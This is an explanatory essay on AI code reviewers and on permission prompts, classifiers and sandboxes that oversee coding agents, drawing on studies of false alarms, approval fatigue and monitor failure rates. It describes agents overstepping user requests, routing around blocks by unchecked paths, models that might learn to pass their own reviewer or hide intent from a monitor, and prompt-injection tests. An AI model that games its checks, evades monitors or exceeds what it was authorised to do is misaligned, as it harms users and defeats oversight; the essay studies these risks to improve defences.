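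A reviewer can still reduce both misses and false alarms. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines of recent open-source commits, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. But in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), all eight models tested on 350 pull requests did worse as the prompt included more of the surrounding code. The results may differ because *SWE-PRBench* gave every model a fixed selection of context, whereas the Codex reviewer can look up what it needs.

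### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let p be the chance that a comment is right, S the time that a correct comment saves, V the time someone spends checking it, and F the further loss if it is wrong, such as a needless change to working code. The expected gain is:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

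This is positive when p × (S + F) is greater than V + F, so the reviewer should comment only if:

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Posting a comment then saves time on average only if the chance that it is correct is above 30/80, or 37.5%. If the comment catches a security hole and saves 100 times as much time, the threshold falls to 30/6,020, or about 0.5%. A comment about a typo may not be worth posting even if it is certain to be correct, because checking it may take longer than the time it saves.

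| Possible finding | S (minutes) | V | F | Comment if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a note to other programmers | 1 | 2 | 20 | 105% (never) |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Security hole | 6,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.5% |

No single threshold suits all three. A reviewer with a threshold of 37.5% would not report a 10% chance of a security hole, even though the comment would save more than nine hours on average. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.5% would give developers too many comments about ordinary bugs, some with only a 1 in 200 chance of being right. So the reviewer has to estimate how serious a flaw would be as well as how likely it is. OpenAI lets users adjust the balance with written instructions, which can differ between parts of a codebase.

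The 0.5% threshold looks better than it is because the formula treats each comment separately, as if a developer who has just read 150 false alarms about security would read the next comment as carefully as the first. If she has stopped reading, a correct comment has no benefit. Facebook dealt with this by sending its less reliable security alarms to security engineers. An AI reviewer could instead try to exploit the suspected vulnerability before reporting it.

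Checking can also take much longer than ten minutes. In a talk with the same title as the article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes dismissing comments from Codex as wrong and learning only after an hour's work that they were right. If V is 60 minutes, the threshold for the ordinary bug rises to 100%, so a reviewer should leave out such comments unless it can explain them better or the flaw is more serious.

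### A sensitive checker for training

While OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks score its attempts and no developer has to read the alarms, so V is close to zero. If F is also small, the formula gives a very low threshold. Missed flaws matter more during training because they lead to the model being rewarded for flawed code. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess the developer's intentions.

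Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checkers in training but not in the product, and they warn that using one checker for both could fail at both. They also recognise that a model that learns to avoid an over-sensitive checker's false alarms may become too cautious or write in a stilted way that annoys users. Le and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a model against a static analyzer.

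### What a code change proves

OpenAI's reviewer checks every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external ones a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

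About half of the comments were therefore effective false positives by Google's definition, far above its 10% limit. But more than 80% of the reactions developers left on comments were positive. Reactions, like clicks on Google's "Not useful" button, leave out everyone who ignored a comment without clicking anything.

A code change made in response to a review comment doesn't prove that the comment was right. The author may find it easier to comply than to argue, and at OpenAI the author often has Codex make the change. Lunghi and colleagues found that models sometimes comply with false alarms. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) describe a command in their company's coding agent, OpenHands, that fixes whatever the automated reviewers flag and repeats until everything passes. This saves people a lot of checking, but when an agent complies with nearly every comment, the number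 of changes is a poor measure of how many comments were correct.

The reverse error can also occur when a developer puts off a fix, or dismisses a correct comment because she didn't spend an hour on it. The true precision could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, though they give no figures. They paid experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, but Trębacz says even these engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. She acknowledges that relying on such metrics could bias the team towards what it can measure and away from the worst cases.

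Some measures directly reward a reviewer for making no comments. Wang and Smith count a pull request with no suggestions as having perfect precision, which is reasonable because some changes need no comment, but it also means that a reviewer that never commented would score 100%.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Sashiko is an AI code reviewer that reviews every patch, or proposed change, that developers send to the main Linux kernel mailing list. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. His employer, Google, pays for the computing. Kernel developers discuss their work in public, so their dispute over Sashiko gives an unusually detailed view of how people react to an AI reviewer.

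In Gushchin's test, quoted in *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 bugs that developers had fixed after the faulty code was merged. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the tool may be above human level in some sense, according to its documentation. But the test leaves out the bugs that human reviewers caught before merging, so it can't show whether Sashiko or human reviewers find more bugs.

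Estimates of the share of Sashiko's reports that are false alarms differ widely. The documentation gives a figure "well within 20%", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of those cases as a grey area. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimates roughly 80–90%. Roeck (2026), replying in the same thread, had found 80–90% of the reports to be correct and trusted them significantly more than human reviews. Neither developer published a count.

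Part of the gap may come from what people count. *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to require patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, objected that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were correct. For example, if each review has two comments, and each comment independently has a 37% chance of being right, then about 60% of reviews contain at least one correct comment (1 − 0.63² ≈ 0.60), but almost two-thirds of all comments are false.

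Developers also disagree about what makes an alarm false. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, pm215 (2026) called an automated tool's false alarms a pure loss. Another reader replied with a Sashiko report about a problem that can't occur in the current code but could after a later change. The report was strictly a false alarm, but the reader thought it might justify adding an explanatory comment to the code.

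Some correct reports are also unwelcome because they leave the patch's author to deal with somebody else's bug. In the data behind *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, 19% of reviews with findings described bugs that existed before the patch, and those bugs took up an average of 28% of the text in those reviews.

In response, Kozlowski stopped reading Sashiko's reports completely. His decision clearly illustrates the third step of the pessimistic argument, and if his estimate is roughly right, it was sensible for ordinary bugs. But the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, expanded their use of Sashiko. At first, it sent its reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer. According to Tso (2026), in the same thread, people were satisfied that the false positive rate was low enough, and the developers decided to have the reviews copied to their whole mailing list. Each part of the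 kernel makes this decision for itself, and so in effect sets its own threshold. The project's founder also backed AI as a useful tool in July, after an argument over Sashiko, Ferreira (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*.

A convincing false alarm could do more damage than an obvious one. A reader replying to Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that a reviewer could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if its other comments led developers to add new bugs. Paf thought this unlikely, having never seen Sashiko wrongly state that something was definitely a bug.

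Two AI reviewers can also contradict each other. In November, Phillip Lougher, who maintains the file system SquashFS, submitted 23 patches. Morton had Claude Fable review them, and it found a bug that could crash the system when debugging output was on. It also flagged a check that Lougher had added in response to a comment from Sashiko, another AI reviewer. OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026), a news report in Russian, says that Lougher found the constant objections exhausting and was close to giving up his role. Morton said most of Fable's other comments didn't need a fix, so a stricter threshold for reporting problems would have spared Lougher much of the work and still caught the bug.

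### What a clean review is worth

Kozlowski originally complained about reviews of patches in which Sashiko found nothing. Sashiko had begun to mark those patches with a "Reviewed-by" tag, which in kernel development is a reviewer's statement that a patch has no serious problems left. Gushchin wanted to save maintainers from looking up the result on a website. Several developers objected that only a person can make such a statement. Jani Nikula added that parts of the graphics code use the tag to record that at least two people were involved in a change. An automated tag could have made it look as though a second person had read the patch. Gushchin paused the tags and agreed to report clean results in plain text.

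Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also call over-reliance a serious risk and want people to treat the reviewer as a support tool rather than a guarantee. Trębacz says some people have begun to rely on its approval as verification. Her team tracks how many problems slip through and considers over-reliance minor so far.

Benchmarks suggest that a clean review is weak evidence that code has no bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs and 46% to 49% of the most serious ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of all the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful.

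Gemini Code Assist's result shows the weakness of favouring precision, because developers who find most of its comments useful may also trust it when it flags nothing. Suppose 10% of changes have a serious flaw and a reviewer flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer finds a third of the flaws, a change it doesn't flag has about a 7% chance of being flawed, down from 10%. If it finds only 8% of them, the chance falls only to 9.7%.

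Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what to merge. They also found that having a model criticise and revise its own review raised the share of bugs found and the share of comments that were useful, for all four models they tested. These reviewers could therefore become less noisy without missing more bugs.

Other benchmarks give broadly similar results. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested four tools, including Codex and Claude Code, which found about 40% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Kumar's eight models found 15% to 31% when they saw only the changed lines. Butler (2026), in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*, reports better figures for Greptile, which Butler's company sells, with 76.2% precision and 50.6% recall. CodeAnt AI's *AI Code Review* explains that Martian, the research lab that runs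 the benchmark, looks at which comments developers act on. The benchmark therefore also uses code changes as a proxy for real bugs.

These scores probably understate what the best models can do in December 2026. GPT-5.2 is well behind the current models, and the two benchmarks from March are older still. The scores also depend on hard judgements about individual comments. In Pereira and colleagues' study, three expert developers labelled 60 of the comments, and agreement between each pair ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. This makes it less surprising that Kozlowski and Roeck disagreed.

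### The same model as author and reviewer

Codex uses the same underlying model, with different instructions, to write and review code. A misunderstanding that led the model to write a flaw could also cause it to miss the flaw in review. In the talk, Trębacz also raises the risk that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer tends to pass.

OpenAI's main reply is that checking code is easier than writing it. A model may have to search widely for a correct change, but it can often disprove a bad one with a few well-chosen tests. Trębacz and colleagues studied this by taking problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varying how much computation a newer reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the newer reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems. But it found fewer on AI-written code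 than on human-written code at every budget, and the gap widened as the budget shrank. A company that spends less on review would therefore lose more recall on code written by its AI agents than on code written by people.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model evades its own checks. They rely on comparisons such as the share of comments that led to changes (46% and 53%), and conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. Shared blind spots could be widespread without affecting that comparison, because the reviewer leaves no comment on a flaw it misses. The computation study has a similar gap. An earlier AI reviewer had found all the problems used in the study's tests, so the tests include no flaws that both generations of reviewer miss.

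AI products often review their own code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, a different product reviewed 45,269, and some had both kinds of review. Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, on their own code than on other products' code. This gives no sign that they review their own code more leniently, but a few heavily reviewed pull requests account for most of the difference, and comment counts don't measure how many flaws a reviewer missed.

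Gushchin's method would be a better test. Researchers could collect bugs in agents' code that were discovered only after the code was in use, then compare how many a reviewer built on the agent's model finds with how many a reviewer built on a different model finds.

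## Whether people ignore warnings about AI agents too

Code review starts after an agent has finished writing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that by then the agent has run commands, installed packages and connected to other computers, and that the effects of these actions may never appear in the code. An agent working on the online shop's invoice feature could test it on the real customer database, delete a year of orders, and still submit a pull request that shows no sign of the deletion.

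The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the developer the agent's next action and lets her approve or refuse it before it runs. The last step of the pessimistic argument is the prediction that developers will develop approval fatigue, meaning that after many harmless requests they will approve new ones without reading them.

### A detector that flags nearly everything

Unlike a static analyzer's alarm, a permission prompt appears before every action that isn't on a list of safe ones, whether or not the action looks suspicious. As a detector of dangerous actions, it over-approximates about as heavily as possible, and almost every action it flags is harmless.

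Developers have to spot the rare approval prompt that matters, just as they do with alarms, but often with less information. A prompt isn't strictly a false alarm, because it doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative design in use. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

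### What users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they clearly read some of what it shows them. But people reject plans because they want something done differently, so an attentive user could reject many plans and very few commands.

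The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow anything that runs through Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found similar rules among Codex users. One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

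*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because people don't file a report when nothing goes wrong.

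Experienced users also supervise differently. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's summary of Anthropic's research, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which they interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. That works when an agent goes off course slowly, but a deletion can finish before anyone can interrupt it.

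### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August article also reports an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

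The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic built to replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

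Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but part of it may occur because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later group. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so long sessions can't explain most of the problem. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues) suggests that people who get used to ordinary notifications may also respond less to security warnings, so the testers may have had this habit before they started.

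*Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment that changed the text in a familiar pop-up. Every participant had seen the pop-up many times before the change, so the experiment couldn't show how attention declines with repetition. Anthropic at least tries to measure that decline in its study.

The biggest weakness of Anthropic's study is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* describes a laboratory study in which over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another laboratory study, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a banking site, but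 only 36% of those using their own passwords did. If real risk reduced approvals in the same proportion, developers would still approve nearly 60% of dangerous commands. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the artificial setting doesn't explain the whole result.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its article justifies making that product the default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the testers' sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. Willison also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

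Anthropic's data from real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, probably for different kinds of task, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the systems didn't flag.

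### When people refuse more often

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a very different result when 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

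The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Some of the overreach was hardly objectionable. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, they refused 68% of the overreaching ones.

This is far above 13.6%, but the two studies differ in many ways. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and 39% of the actions overstepped the request. Anthropic's testers saw many more prompts, and only one showed the planted command. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Yan's study shows that people can reject a fair share of bad actions when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

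Another 35 participants could set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. These rules reduce the number of prompts only if people choose "allow" or "never", but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the assistant asked about.

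### Hospitals, browsers and air traffic control

Researchers studied noisy alarms in other fields long before coding agents existed. In adult intensive care units, devices raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% of them need no action, according to research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Estimates of the share of false alarms vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86% to 99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that found 15.3%. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. An alarm may correctly report a dip in oxygen that ends within seconds, much like the correct alarms that Google counts as effective false positives.

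Nurses do stop responding to alarms, sometimes with serious results. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing an alarm without checking it after it had sounded for days. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was on silent. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, though that category includes causes other than alarm fatigue.

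The evidence from browser warnings is more mixed. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed over 25 million warnings from Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. They clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's security certificate warnings, which often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. So far, these results fit the idea that people ignore imprecise warnings.

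But Firefox users clicked through only 33.0% of the same kind of certificate warning. Firefox required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered a user's exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so a Chrome user who kept returning to one misconfigured site would have been counted many times. Design and repeated warnings may therefore explain much of the difference. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 people just after they had seen a real warning. Their reasons for ignoring it varied with the situation, and habituation did not stand out as the main one.

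Air traffic control is the clearest counterexample. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) reports the same finding for 497 alerts, but it is by the same team and probably uses much the same data.

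Wickens and colleagues used the aircraft's tracks to determine which alerts were true, so they could tell when not responding was sensible and when it was dangerous. Other studies of controllers distinguish the two less reliably. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisances, but they based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded. Their estimate therefore can't show whether controllers were right to ignore an alert, and a count of effective false positives has the same limitation.

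The reassuring result may not apply to permission prompts. Controllers were already following the aircraft and could judge the danger, while a developer looking at a one-line command often can't see what it will do. The controllers' alerts were also far more precise than permission prompts. Precision can be much worse elsewhere in air traffic control than in the centres Wickens and colleagues studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace were false.

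### Inattention or a sensible use of time?

Ignoring a prompt can be reasonable. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes ten seconds to read, a developer who reads every prompt spends about 2.8 hours for each dangerous action she sees. That time is well spent if the action would wipe a shop's order database, but not if it would overwrite a file she could restore in a minute, or if the danger is inside a script that the prompt doesn't show.

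A flight simulator study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found a similar tradeoff. Student pilots performed a task much like flying while watching for other aircraft. As the alerts became less reliable, the students followed them less often and did better at the flying task. They appear to have shifted their attention to where it was more useful.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether people still respond to the alerts that matter. The air traffic controllers did, but Anthropic's testers mostly missed commands that were clearly dangerous, so they can't have been reading each prompt and dismissing only the harmless ones. We can't tell from the experiment whether they had stopped noticing the text or had decided that reading it wasn't worth the effort in a test where nothing could go wrong.

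The right remedy depends on why people ignore warnings. A more striking prompt might help if they have stopped noticing, but if they have decided that reading isn't worth the effort, they need fewer prompts, better information or a stronger reason to care. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseer catches them. A company that planted such errors in its own developers' real projects would get a better measure of attention than Anthropic's experiment does.

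### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. Claude Code still reads files without asking, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review and undo those edits. A classifier checks nearly every other action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway it toward approval.

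The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. In March, Anthropic reported that the first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage can only add misses, because it can clear actions that the first stage flagged but doesn't review those that the first stage passed.

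Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is dangerous:

| Check | Dangerous actions flagged, of 100 | Harmless actions flagged, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| First stage alone | 93 | about 8,500 | 1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 400 | 17% |

The second stage lets through ten more dangerous actions but avoids about 8,100 false alarms. A person reviewing actions in the first row could stop all 100 dangerous ones, but would stop about 14 if they refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did.

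The miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The classifier has no specification of what the user has authorised, so it has to infer this from a few messages.

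Even with both stages, about five out of six blocks in the table are false, a higher share of false alarms than Tencent's 76%. But people don't have to read most of them, because the agent is told why it was blocked and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually means that the agent has to try once more, much as it does after a proof is rejected.

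In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. By August, after the tester study, it had concluded that few people do this, and it made auto mode the default on most plans. From version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. The agent needs permission only for actions outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on these requests in place of the user.

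Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have required an interruption for each of the remaining 720, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

These figures show how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how many of the seven refusals were correct. In a separate test, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. This can't show whether it is safer than auto mode, because the two companies used different tests. Auto mode's 83% came from real cases, and it stopped 94.3% of the artificial attempts to leak data in Anthropic's own set.

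Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their own testers found ways to mislead it, and it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox. It also isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests have produced much worse results than the companies' own. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what it could touch, such as one to cancel "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Some of these were file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. The classifier missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked.

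Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their April test. But vague requests are common in ordinary work. The high rates of both errors show that the classifier often failed to distinguish actions the user had authorised from those they hadn't, and wasn't just too lenient.

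A different problem, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify in *Shall We Approve?*, is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. The command `make clean` deletes whatever the project's build file tells it to, which could be temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A person reading the prompt therefore faces the same gap between a program's text and its behaviour as an automated check does.

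Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection, records what changes, and has a language model compare the effects with the user's request. If the model flags a mismatch, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of runs with Claude Code's auto mode, and in 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier.

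Caper also reduced false blocks. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with exactly the same command. The model in Caper blocked 61.8% of the twins without a record of the effects and 1.0% with it. Better information reduced both kinds of error, as running the program did in Le and colleagues' tests of AI-written code.

Wu and colleagues were testing their own system. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results are evidence about auto mode's design, not about the product Anthropic sells. They left out Auto-review because most of the harm in their tests would have happened inside the Codex sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Caper can't undo effects outside its own sandbox, and a program may behave differently when it runs again.

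Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack both products with prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no approval system, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about Auto-review, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

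### Where the parallel breaks down

Permission prompts share the features that led developers to neglect static analyzers. They are frequent, the actions that trigger them are almost always harmless, and people find ways to switch them off. The prediction that people will dismiss them is therefore well supported, even if Anthropic's experiment exaggerates how often they do.

Ignoring a warning about an agent's action can do more harm than ignoring one about code. If a developer ignores an alarm about the invoice feature, a test or a reviewer may still catch the flaw before any customer sees it. But if she approves a command that deletes the order database, a later check may be too late to save the data. A company might therefore need a lower share of false alarms in prompts about irreversible actions than it could accept in code comments, because false alarms lead people to stop paying attention.

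But oversight can still work when people dismiss prompts, because a person doesn't have to make every decision. A sandbox can contain most actions, and a classifier can check the rest before a person does. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Facebook's security engineers similarly checked Zoncolan's alarms before developers saw them, but a classifier can check every action in seconds.

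A blocked agent can try another way, so false blocks do less harm, but the agent may also reach the forbidden result by a route that nobody checks. Ji and colleagues saw agents edit files directly when the usual command wasn't available, with no sign that they meant to evade the classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI both stop an agent after repeated blocks, which limits the number of attempts but doesn't help if the second attempt succeeds.

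People still make some of the decisions, and Anthropic recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. They now see far fewer prompts than before, but Yan's study gives little evidence that this makes them read each one more carefully. In one group of 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten actions, seven of which were overreach, to the participants. They should have refused 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for participants who decided on every action themselves. Even so, they refused slightly less of the overreach (53.9% against 59.6%). The difference could be chance, and the session took only about 11 minutes, so people might learn to take rarer prompts more seriously over months of use.
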